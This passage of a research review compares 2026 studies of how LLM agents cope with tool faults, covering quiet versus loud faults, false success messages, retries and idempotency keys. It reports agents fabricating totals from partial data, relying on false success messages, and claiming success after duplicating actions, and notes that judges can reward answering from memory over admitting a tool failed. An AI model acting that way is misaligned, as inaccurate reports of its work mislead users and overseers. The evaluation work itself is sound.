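Tool bypass was not much more common under faults. Iannillo and colleagues, who define it as fulfilment of at least 4 with tool use below 2, found 27 such runs with faults and 21 in the matching clean runs. These answers make up a larger share of the credit under faults mainly because other runs lose so much of theirs. The 16% includes credit from these 27 runs and from others with fulfilment scores below 4.

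The correction relies on the same judge, which can misread tool use. In one run about upcoming conferences, the tool failed and the agent noted in its reasoning that it would have to rely on its own knowledge. The judge still gave it 9.8 for tool use, so the correction does not reduce its credit. Another agent said it could not reach a map search and offered a different approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. An agent trained to maximize such scores would learn to answer from memory instead of admitting that a tool had failed.

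### Whether the agent could have known

A correct grade still leaves open what kind of mistake the agent made. If the orders tool says a refund went through when it did not, an agent that repeats this to the manager has given a false answer. It may have ignored evidence that the refund had failed, or it may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, separate these cases by recording when two events happen:

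- T_E is the step by which the agent can see enough evidence to contradict the false information.
- T_S is the first step after the fault at which the agent says or does something that depends on the affected fact.

The agent gets the evidence in time to prevent the first use if T_E comes before T_S, and too late if T_E comes after T_S. If the evidence never appears, T_E is infinite.

He and colleagues say an agent adopts a fault when it treats the false information as true in a message or action. They record the first time this happens as T_U. T_U can come later than T_S because an agent may first mention the information cautiously ("the system says the change went through, but I'll check") and rely on it only later.

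The paper's main example is an airline reservation from τ-bench. A customer asks to change a flight, and the agent sends the update. The injector suppresses the change but returns a success message, so the stored reservation keeps the old flight. The evidence arrives in time if the agent rereads the reservation before telling the customer that the flight has changed, and late if it checks only afterwards.

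An odd detail counts as evidence against a false message only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the message, concerns the same item and request, and is untouched by the injector. It must also be enough to contradict the message, given what the agent already knows. For example, a product's current catalogue price does not refute a different price on an old order, because prices change.

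Before using a case, He and colleagues also had to show that some permitted sequence of calls would reveal the evidence in time, so an agent that never saw the evidence could have found it. They built 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, and collected 1,191 faulted runs from five models. A model received the faulted version of a task only after solving the clean one.

The main analysis includes 141 runs with the suppressed reservation change. The number of runs in each row below is calculated from the percentages published for each model.

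| When the contradicting evidence became visible | Runs | Runs that adopted the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the fact | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Agents adopted a false success message in 101 of 141 runs (72%), which supports the claim that such messages spread. This total does not show that agents ignored contradicting evidence. In the 57 runs where the agent saw that evidence in time, it adopted the message in 17 (30%). In another 27 runs, the agent adopted the message and saw the evidence only after acting on it, which brings the number of adopting runs with contradicting evidence at any point to 44.

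In the other 84 adopting runs, the agent relied on the message without checking it. Whether that is a serious failing depends on the task, since few people would reread every booking after a success message. Requiring the agent to reread each record after a change could help in these runs, but the 17 runs in which the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation would need a different mitigation.

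Comparing the table's rows doesn't show how much timely evidence helps, because the agents determined when they saw it. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the message once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it and adopted the message in all 30. Comparing the first row with the third therefore largely compares different models, and He and colleagues call such comparisons by timing descriptive, not causal.

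They came closer to a causal test by removing an interface cue to read the reservation back and comparing 115 matched pairs of runs. Without the cue, the number of runs with evidence before first use fell from 54 to 0, and the number in which the agent adopted the false message rose from 76 to all 115. This is good evidence that the cue affects how often agents are misled. It does not prove that the timing of the evidence fully explains the effect, since removing the cue may also change the agent's approach in other ways.

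In another test, the reservation was changed to agree with the false message, so rereading it would reveal nothing. Adoption rose from 47 of the 56 pairs to all 56. The agents that had avoided the mistake therefore seem to have depended on what the reservation said, not just on checking it.

Agents can also miss visible evidence of a fault. In another fault, the injector changed the return date of a round trip to a date before the outward flight. The same reply included the outward date, so the contradiction was visible from the start, but agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. T_E records when an agent had the information it needed to notice a fault, but cannot show whether the agent noticed it.

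The result also depends on which moment the researcher scores. Of the 17 runs that adopted the false success message despite timely evidence, 14 still endorsed it at the end. Of the 27 in which the evidence came later, 26 had dropped it by the end. A score based on the agent's final position would therefore favour the runs with late evidence, although those agents had already misled the customer. He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether the agent prevented the error, later revised its view, or repaired the damage. An agent that eventually recognizes the flight is unchanged has revised its view but has not repaired the damage, because the customer still needs the new flight.

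### Finding these moments automatically

Human reviewers could locate these events reliably. When all three reviewers identified a first reliance on the false information, they chose the same step in 84 of 86 runs. Automated judges did much worse. Given a description of the specific fault and the evidence that would refute it, a language-model judge found 83% of the runs in which the agent had adopted the fault, but it identified the exact step of first reliance in only 49%.

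The judge also tended to mistake the presence of a fault for reliance on it. It gave a verdict on 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not adopted the false information, and wrongly flagged 16 of them. By comparison, it wrongly flagged 5 of 32 clean runs.

When He and colleagues adapted AgentRx, a tool that diagnoses failures from an agent's transcript, to their benchmark, it found 93% of adopting runs when contradicting evidence had appeared in time but only 9% when it had never appeared. Without a contradiction in the transcript, an automated grader has as little evidence of the fault as the agent did. Runs without such evidence make up more than half of adoptions for the suppressed reservation change, so a benchmark that relied on this kind of grader would miss most cases in which the agent never checked.

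## Findings that agree across environments, and findings that conflict

A result from a single simulator may depend on how that simulator works. If agents miss a shortened refund list in one simulated shop, the cause may be specific to that shop, such as a list format without a row count. That is less likely if they also miss damaged results in a real database and in another team's simulator.

This report has already mentioned six of the seven studies that allow such comparisons. The seventh, *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), simulates a retailer with 1,665 tools. Agents cannot see all the tools at once and must search for the ones they need. In some runs, broken or misleading tools replace useful ones in the search results.

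| Study | Backend | Models used as agents | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Stateful Python simulation | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each as a reasoning and a standard variant | 1,920 trials, 384 of them clean |
| Kaynar and colleagues (RetryRealistic) | Sandbox | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,100 faulted runs |
| Zhu and colleagues (ToolMaze) | Hand-written simulation | Nine, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 400 tasks, each run clean and with four faults |
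| Mazumder and Lia (AgentCheck) | Fixed replies | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini | 120 scenarios per agent |
| Liu and colleagues (PlanBench-XL) | Simulated shop database | Ten, including GPT-5.4 | 327 tasks |
| *Beyond Function Calling* (ToolBench-X) | Python simulation | Twelve, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,106 tasks |
| Iannillo and colleagues (MCP-Injector) | Live servers | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 450 faulted runs |

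The studies measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable, but we can check whether the differences within each study are in the same direction.

### Agents miss quiet faults more often

Kraishan measured detection directly. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. These rates are 64.5 and 32 percentage points above the 26.8% baseline from clean runs.

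The three loud faults call for different responses. The agent can retry after a timeout, but it needs another approach after losing a tool and has to rewrite the call after a parameter's name changes. Yet the three detection rates were within half a point of each other, which suggests that agents were reacting to the error message. A corrupted value comes with no error message, so the agent has to compare the value with what it expected. Kraishan's injector changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, and a person might also miss some of these changes.

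RetryRealistic supports the same conclusion with a different measure, the agent's final answer. The table shows how the runs with injected faults ended, averaged over the four models.

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
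| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Command ends with an error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault. In one run, an agent added up half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low, because it includes runs in which the fault never triggered or had no data to remove.

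Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault type than on the model. In their analysis, fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so neither factor explains much of why only some runs end in fabrication.

### Changing only the reply

Partial data and denied permission do not affect the same set of tasks, which weakens comparisons between fault types. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that changed only the reply and kept the target tool, the injection point and the persistence fixed. They used 27 tasks, with three runs per model for each reply.

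Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was a misleading partial result and in 16.0% when it was an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the content of the reply causes the fabrication, since the experimenters changed nothing else.

A third version returned a valid but empty result, and agents fabricated in 19.8% of those runs, far less often than with the partial result. Neither result included an error message, so the missing message can be only part of the explanation. Unlike an empty list, half a list of refunds gives the agent amounts to add up.

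A clear denial reduced fabrication much less in the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, than in DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a denial, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% and 33%.

### The same pattern in other simulators

Loud and quiet transient faults in ToolMaze are useful to compare because a single retry clears either kind. Zhu and colleagues warned agents in their instructions that tools might fail. Averaged over the nine models, agents then recovered from 81.4% of loud transient faults but only about 28% of quiet ones. They clearly knew how to retry, so most of the gap probably comes from failing to notice that they needed to. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, at 20.5 points, because agents recovered from only 38.1% of the loud ones.

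Strong models also did much worse when faults were quiet than when they were loud. Without the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 71.25% of clean tasks, 59.75% of tasks with a loud transient fault and 6.75% of tasks with a quiet one.

In AgentCheck, the five agents together passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool timed out, returned an error code, denied access or changed its field names. They passed only 47.5% of those in which the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. For example, when asked for India's current population, three of the five gave an outdated figure from the 2011 census, although the tool's reply included the year. The remaining scenarios test attacks. Across all 120 scenarios, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105 and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77.

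Part of AgentCheck's gap may come from how Mazumder and Lia assembled the scenarios. They adapted 36 of the 40 tool-failure scenarios from Sigdel and Baral's ToolMisuseBench but wrote all 40 bad-data scenarios themselves, so the bad-data group may be harder. They suggest treating the findings from that group as a hypothesis.

The results of AgentCheck and RetryRealistic also conflict on empty replies. In AgentCheck, silently empty results were the hardest of the twelve fault types, with 21 passes in 50 attempts. In RetryRealistic, they were only slightly worse than a denial. Differences between the tasks may explain this. An empty list seems to answer a manager who asks whether there were any refunds last month, but not one who asks for the average refund.

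Liu and colleagues likewise report that agents in PlanBench-XL were especially vulnerable to failures that gave no explicit error. Some of these failures are still obvious. In one of their examples, a substitute for the refund-status tool gives the status as "tuna".

### Missing a fault and failing the task

The findings differ more on which faults ruin the most tasks. In ToolMaze, quiet faults did the most damage. In RetryRealistic, agents answered correctly more often when a tool returned partial data than when it denied permission or required a login. In Kraishan's study, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery.

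Some of this disagreement comes from scoring. Kraishan's recovery measure compares records, so it misses a wrong value that the agent reads and passes on without storing. RetryRealistic grades the answer, but an agent that can't open a file has little to base a correct answer on, even if it understands the error.

In ToolBench-X, average accuracy across the twelve models was nearly the same when tools timed out or crashed (33%) as when sources conflicted (32%), even though timeouts and crashes are usually easier to notice. Accuracy was highest, at 58%, when the format of the result changed, such as by an added unit or an extra layer of nesting. In that case the tool still supplies the correct value, and the agent only has to extract it. Accuracy was lowest, at 26%, when software between the agent and the tool dropped or altered part of the request. The hazards were tested on different tasks,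 so some of these differences may reflect the tasks themselves.

In Kraishan's trials, agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6%) as when they missed it (55.7%). That comparison mixes fault types, and the fault agents missed most often was also one of the easiest to recover from. Within a fault type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. When Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically clear.

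The studies agree more closely that agents have more trouble when a fault forces a longer or more complex detour. ToolMaze agents recovered best when a broken tool had a direct substitute, and did worse when they had to replace a whole sequence of calls or handle several branches. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. Kraishan's agents took about 1.5 extra steps after losing a tool and 0.5 after a timeout.

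A permanent fault doesn't always require a long workaround, though. "Not found" faults in RetryRealistic never clear, but agents still answered correctly in 58.6% of those runs, nearly as often as after a timeout. One likely reason is that an agent can list the directory and look for the right file.

### How independent the studies are

Several of these results come from overlapping sets of tasks. ToolMisuseBench supplied most of AgentCheck's tool-failure scenarios, so if agents cope well with timeouts in both, the two results are only partly independent. *Outcome Monitors* runs newer models, such as Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M3, on 80 of ToolMaze's more complex workflows, all with quiet faults. *DynaWeave* (2026) also reports ToolMaze scores. Such studies can show that a result holds for other models, but not that it holds in another environment.

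Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to generate the ToolMaze tasks, and these two models took the top two places in the overall ranking. They may be the most capable models tested, but a model could have an advantage on tasks it helped to write.

Kraishan's study, RetryRealistic and ToolMaze are the most independent of the group. They use different tasks, tool code and methods of corrupting replies, so their agreement on quiet faults is unlikely to come from one faulty simulator. However, all three corrupt replies artificially. Kraishan's 58.8% would probably rise if the injector multiplied every number by a thousand, and fall if it changed each by 1%. The agreement therefore supports the direction of the difference much more than its size.

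This agreement has also not been shown for live services. Iannillo and colleagues ran their experiment on live servers, but their main results combine loud and quiet faults, so the experiment does not test the contrast between the two.

### Does a larger model cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for the two models they tested. In RetryRealistic, however, the larger Llama model recovered much more often than the smaller one. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answer in 18.9% of faulted runs and Llama 3.1 70B in 33.0%, while fabrication fell from 25.9% to 18.7%. (The labels give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

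Kaynar and colleagues count how many faulted runs end correctly, while Iannillo and colleagues measure what share of its clean score a model keeps under faults. A model can improve on the first measure without improving on the second. In Kaynar and colleagues' results, the small Llama model correctly completes 18.9% of faulted runs and the large one 33.0%. They publish no results for clean runs, but if the clean scores were, hypothetically, 40% and 70%, each model would keep about 47% of its clean score, and size would bring no benefit by the second measure.

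Iannillo and colleagues also tested their two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, without faults, and both scored a little over 8 out of 10. The larger model was hardly better, so these tasks are a weak test of how model size affects performance.

The estimated difference in the share retained was almost zero (−0.009), but the interval around it (−0.39 to 0.37) is so wide that the larger model could have kept nearly twice as large a share as the smaller one, or almost nothing. The researchers say they cannot exclude a modest effect in either direction.

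The larger model also finished fewer faulted runs than the smaller one, 91.1% against 95.6%. However, 18 of its 20 unfinished runs hit the 50-minute time limit. Both models ran on consumer computers, where a larger model may simply be slower.

In a third comparison, ToolMaze reports that across six open models, each tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in clean task completion and 4.9 points in recovery. Size seems to have helped with both, though less with recovery. But the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The two gains are also not on the same scale, because a run can count as a recovery in ToolMaze without finishing the task.

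Comparing two Qwen3.5 models from the same table removes some of those differences. Without a warning, the 397-billion-parameter model completed 18.75% of tasks with a loud permanent fault, and the 35-billion-parameter model completed 16.5%. With quiet faults, the smaller model did better, completing 6.25% against 3.25% when the fault was transient and 4.5% against 2.25% when it was permanent. Each gap is only 9 to 12 tasks out of 400, so these results show no clear effect of model size on handling faults.

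A shop that switches to a larger model will probably get more correct refund totals, with or without tool faults. These studies do not establish whether the larger model would lose a smaller share of its performance when the orders tool fails.

### Does reasoning help?

Two other results appear to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed fewer faults than standard models from the same family, by 9.3 points. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing agents' written reasoning raised their fabrication rate by 8.3 points.

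Kraishan tested what a private reasoning phase adds by comparing pairs of models. In each pair, the reasoning model works through a problem in a separate phase before it acts, limited here to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The standard model has no such phase but can still write comments between calls, and the instructions told every model to work step by step. Kaynar and colleagues tested what happens when an agent acts without explaining itself, by running the same four models with and without the text they normally write before each action. An agent could do worse when a reasoning phase is added and also when its written explanations are removed.

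The outcomes differ too. Kraishan's judge relies on what the agent writes, but a reasoning model might notice in its private reasoning that a refund list is too short and then make a different call without mentioning the problem. Unless the judge also reads that reasoning, it will record the fault as missed.

Kraishan's other results are consistent with this possibility. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often than their counterparts, even though they seemed to notice less. Kraishan prefers another explanation, that extra deliberation helps a model more with finding alternatives than with checking a returned value. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

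The drop in detection also varied by model family, from 16.6 points for Qwen to 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the 95% interval for DeepSeek includes zero. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. Kraishan acknowledges that three pairs are too few to establish a general property of reasoning models.

RetryRealistic's result is more uniform. Without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and it rose for every model and every fault type. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. Correct answers stayed almost level, at 45.6% and 45.5%, so the extra fabrications replaced responses in which agents admitted that they hadn't found the answer.

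The two studies agree on correct outcomes. Reasoning made no clear difference to recovery in Kraishan's pairs (−2.4 points, interval −9.3 to 4.5) and almost no difference to correct answers in RetryRealistic. An experiment that switched both kinds of reasoning on and off in the same models and scored detection and fabrication together would show whether any real conflict remains.

In ToolBench-X, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B completed 41.9% of tasks with its reasoning mode on and 37.2% with it off. The gain was 7 to 8 percentage points for crashed tools and altered requests, and about 3 points for the other hazards. Better general problem-solving could produce this gain without any special skill at handling faults.

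*ScrambleToolBench* (Chen and Poria, 2026) found that additional reasoning helped less when tools changed their behaviour partway through a series of tasks. Its agents get no documentation and must discover by trial and error what each tool does. With additional reasoning, they tried more possibilities by brute force but were no better at deducing what had changed. This resembles Kraishan's finding that agents changed plans more often without recovering more often, although relearning an unfamiliar tool is a different problem from handling a timeout.

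### Does the agent framework matter?

Iannillo and colleagues also compared three agent frameworks. Under faults, the LangChain agent's score fell by about 4.3 points out of 10. The MCP-Bench agent's score fell by 0.93 points more than the LangChain agent's, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.86. The score of the agent built with OpenAI's software fell by 0.84 points more than the LangChain agent's, with an interval that includes zero. These differences are barely distinguishable from chance, and the agents faced different numbers of faults.

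The frameworks led to different behaviour after a failure. The MCP-Bench agent, which makes a new plan each round, tended to switch tools. The other two agents more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer.

In AgentCheck, Mazumder and Lia ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in a plain tool-calling loop and in a ReAct loop and found no overall difference. It passed 96 of 120 scenarios in both, and its results for individual fault types never differed by more than one scenario. But Gemini passed all 40 tool-failure scenarios in both loops, so those scenarios could not reveal a difference. AgentCheck also changes only one reply per run, whereas most faults in the live experiment were permanent and affected every tool. A framework's rules for switching tools or giving up should matter more when failures continue.

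### Which models the results cover

The most capable agents in these seven studies include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all in ToolMaze. SSCBench, He and colleagues' study of false success messages, included the later GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer still, appears in RetryRealistic only as the judge that grades the answers, so the seven studies don't directly measure how it behaves when its own tools fail.

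DeepSeek's V4 models recovered most often in RetryRealistic and passed the most scenarios in AgentCheck, so they led on two backends. But both studies compared them only with smaller or older models, so this is weak evidence of how they would compare with the leading models of late 2026.

The ToolMaze results give no reason to assume that newer models notice more quiet faults, though they may. Without a warning, MiniMax-M2.7 completed only 56.5% of clean tasks, far fewer than Gemini, but it did slightly better than Gemini on tasks with a quiet transient fault. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least in RetryRealistic, but still did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

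## Comparing retries and other handling of failed calls

If a larger or newer model doesn't handle faults reliably, the shop can change the software around its tool calls. That software can repeat a failed call, send the job to another tool, check whether an action has already happened, or label a request so that the service recognizes a repeat. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly in simulations, and which one looks best can depend on how long they assume faults last.

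### How each mitigation works

A retry rule catches an error before the agent sees it and sends the same request again. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents built on small language models, includes a typical version. After a recoverable error such as a network failure, the software waits, tries again, and gives up after a set number of attempts. The waits grow longer each time:

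delay = d · 2ᵏ · (1 + jitter)

Here d is a base delay, k is the number of failures so far, and jitter is an adjustment, usually random, that stops many clients from retrying at the same moment.

The rule also has to specify which errors to retry. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) sets out retry conditions for calls to language-model providers, which would also suit many tools. The software may retry after a timeout, a dropped connection, a missing response, a server error or a rate limit, but not after a failed login or a malformed reply to a successful request.

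Switching sends the job to a different tool. If the orders tool fails, the refund agent could total the refunds from the payments tool. This can get around a permanent fault, but only if a substitute exists, the agent is allowed to use it, and it holds equivalent data. A payments tool might date each refund by when the money left the account, and so give a different total for the month than the orders tool would.

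The other two mitigations are for calls that change something. Suppose the agent asks the payments tool to send a customer a $50 refund, and the call times out. With verify-before-retry, the software checks whether the refund exists and repeats the request only if it doesn't. With an idempotency key, the software attaches a unique identifier to the request and reuses it on every retry. This works only if the payments service checks the identifier against those it has already processed and doesn't send another $50 when it finds a match.

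Agents also retry calls and switch tools without any such software. In Iannillo and colleagues' live-server experiment, agents switched tools after 57% of failed calls, retried after 21%, and answered without the tool after 22%. In one run, the agent retried the same failing tool 12 times in a row. Almost all the faults delivered in that experiment were permanent, so retries had little chance of working.

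### Retries on AgentCheck's weakest agent

Mazumder and Lia tested a retry rule on Llama 3.3 70B, the agent with the lowest score in AgentCheck. They used ten cases of each fault type. The table gives the number of cases the agent passed.

| Fault | No mitigation | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 |
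| Irrelevant answer | 3 | 2 |
| Silently empty result | 1 | 2 |

Retries raised success on timeouts and denied permission from 30% to 100%, and on server errors from 50% to 100%. In one timeout case, a tool that validates scheduled jobs returned no response, and the agent reported the job as valid anyway. With the retry rule, the tool returned its actual result and the agent reported it. On stale data, which arrives without an error to trigger a retry, success stayed at 3 or 4 cases out of 10 with every mitigation Mazumder and Lia tried.

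The result for denied permission depends heavily on how the fault is simulated. AgentCheck breaks a single call, so the retry gets the normal reply. But a real service that denies permission will usually deny it again a second later. In RetryRealistic, Kaynar and colleagues made this fault persist through every retry, so a retry rule alone would recover none of these cases.

The small changes in the lower half of the table are probably noise, since the same agent without mitigation scored differently in AgentCheck's main comparison, passing eight server-error cases instead of five and one irrelevant-answer case instead of three. The seven extra passes on timeouts are much harder to attribute to chance. Adding more mitigations did not always help. When Mazumder and Lia combined retries with format handling and a filter for malicious instructions, the agent passed only six of the ten timeout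 cases.

### How the fault profile can decide the winner

Some simple arithmetic shows how much persistence matters. The success rates in this comparison are illustrations, not measurements of real mitigations.

In RetryRealistic, each retry clears a transient fault half the time, so two retries would recover 75% of transient faults (1 − 0.5²) and no permanent ones. In the GitHub reports that Iannillo and colleagues used for their fault profile, only 8.7% of faults were not permanent. If all of those cleared at the same rate, two retries would recover about 6.6% of all faults (0.75 × 8.74%).

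Now suppose a switching rule recovers 40% of faults, whether transient or permanent. If t is the share of faults that are transient, retries do better when:

0.75t > 0.40, or t > 0.53

So retrying works better only if more than 53% of the faults are transient. The table compares the two rules, and a third that retries twice and then switches, under four fault profiles.

| Fault profile | Transient share | Retry twice | Switch | Retry twice, then switch |
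|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub reports | 8.7% | 6.6% | 40% | 43.9% |
| RetryRealistic's nine faults, if equally common | 33.3% | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Half transient | 50% | 37.5% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Mostly transient | 80% | 60% | 40% | 76% |

An experimenter could therefore make either simple rule win without changing the agent, the tasks or the rules. With one retry allowed, retrying wins only if more than 80% of faults are transient, and with three the threshold drops to about 46%.

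The combined rule recovers the most in every row, assuming that switching still works 40% of the time after the retries have failed. But it makes two useless calls for every permanent fault, and about nine in ten faults in the first row are permanent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a call costs and what harm a repeated call can do, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### Matching the response to the fault

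*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests software that chooses a response for each fault. The software detects a problem, classifies the likely cause and picks a matching action. For example, it waits and retries after a timeout, rewrites a request that the tool rejected, or fetches fresh data to replace stale data. It then checks the result, and stops when it reaches its limit on recovery attempts.

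The main experiment used 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and a fixed program in place of the language model. At each eligible step, a fault occurred with a probability between 0 and 0.5. The 9,000 runs were divided equally among five methods. The self-healing software completed 98.8% of tasks, plain retries 94.5%, starting again with a new plan 93.8%, and a workflow with no recovery 70.1%. At the two highest fault rates, self-healing completed 97.3% and plain retries 86.7%.

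In a separate test, Babu and Agrawal gave three of the methods the same number of recovery attempts. With one attempt, self-healing completed 94.0% of tasks, replanning 88.2% and retries 85.3%. With five, all three completed at least 99%. Replanning was slightly ahead of retries at every number of attempts tested, although it had been slightly behind in the main experiment. Which of the two does better therefore depends on the test conditions, even within one simulator.

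Plain retries did surprisingly well on faults that should outlast them. Among runs with an injected fault, those using plain retries completed 64.4% of tasks when a tool was unavailable and 73.1% when data was stale, compared with 62.9% after a timeout. In AgentCheck, retries did nothing for stale data. One reason for the difference is that stale data in this experiment triggered a failure signal, so the software retried the call. Another is probably that faults often disappeared on a retry, because the random seed for each fault depends on the recovery attempt and each retry therefore appears to get a new draw.

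If so, even an "unavailable" tool was only briefly unavailable. Keeping each fault in place across attempts would probably lower the score for plain retries sharply. It might also lower the score for the self-healing software, which retries and fetches data again too. The seed also depends on the method, so two methods may have been tested with different faults on the same task, although Babu and Agrawal describe the fault schedules as matched.

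Babu and Agrawal also ran a small test in which a live language model chose the tools. All three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so this test doesn't distinguish between them. They acknowledge that they wrote the tasks and faults themselves, which may favour their own software, and that their results do not establish reliability in production.

### When the action succeeds but the reply gets lost

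When a call to issue a $50 refund times out, the agent receives the same error whether the request never arrived or the service sent the money and only the reply was lost. The agent should retry only if the request never arrived.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses the problem like this:

Γ(h) = Γ(h′), but A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

Here h and h′ are two possible histories, Γ is what the agent can see, and A is the set of safe next actions. The agent sees the same thing in both histories, but no action is safe in both, so even a very capable model can only guess. The tool's designer can solve this by letting the agent find out which history is real, for example through a status check, or by making one action safe in both with an idempotency key.

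Wang tested such protections on three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the task, the fault and the underlying service the same. Across 72 matched pairs of runs in which the reply was lost after the action, the better interface reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points (95% interval: 37.5 to 76.4).

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) avoids rewarding agents for lucky retries by replaying each decision in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent saw. It counts a retry as justified only if an idempotency key makes it safe or the agent has proof that the first attempt never ran.

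They also found that small changes in wording can affect whether an agent reuses a valid key. When the prompt called an extra key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. Having the software attach the key may therefore be safer than leaving the choice to the model.

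### Checking before retrying

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined verify-before-retry with idempotency keys. Their software works as follows:

1. It sends the request with a key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, it stops.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it waits and then checks whether the intended change has happened.
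4. If the change is there, it reports success. If not, it sends the request again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

The tests used a simulator and one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to set up a customer account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator produced timeouts after the action, changes that took time to become visible, partly completed actions and conflicts with other updates. Each row of the table covers 25 runs with plain retries and 25 with the checking software, for a total of 300 runs across the table.

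| Task | Fault level | Success, plain retries | Success, with checks | Duplicates, plain retries | Duplicates, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

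Success rates alone would not show most of the benefit on the invoice task. With plain retries at the high fault level, 96% of runs succeeded but 76% produced duplicate effects. On the customer task, every run with the checking software succeeded, though 20% produced duplicates, so a run could evidently count as a success even if the agent had done something twice.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit over an ordinary agent, because the researchers told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. They also describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but the p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.0622 at the medium level. They acknowledge that two simulated workflows, with hand-written checks for each, may not represent production services.

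A smaller test on the customer task separated the effect of checking from that of retrying. Plain retries had about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Checking without retrying had 80% success and 20% duplicates, while checking and then retrying had 72% and 28%. Mansoor and colleagues used different settings for this test, so its figures aren't comparable with the table. The results suggest that most of the benefit came from the check, and that a retry can still do harm after a check finds nothing.

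Retrying a call can duplicate an action when the first request is merely slow. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told frontier models to perform an action exactly once. They duplicated it in 0.5% of cases when an immediate check could reveal what had happened, 56% when the first request was still on its way, and 74% when the network had delivered the request twice.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one action unless there is a limit on how late a request can arrive. In the refund example, if the agent checks, finds nothing and retries, the first request may still arrive and the customer gets $100. If it doesn't retry, the first request may never arrive and the customer gets nothing. Offering an idempotency key on every such call reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so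 a benchmark that relied on their final messages would miss most duplicates.

### What idempotency keys leave unresolved

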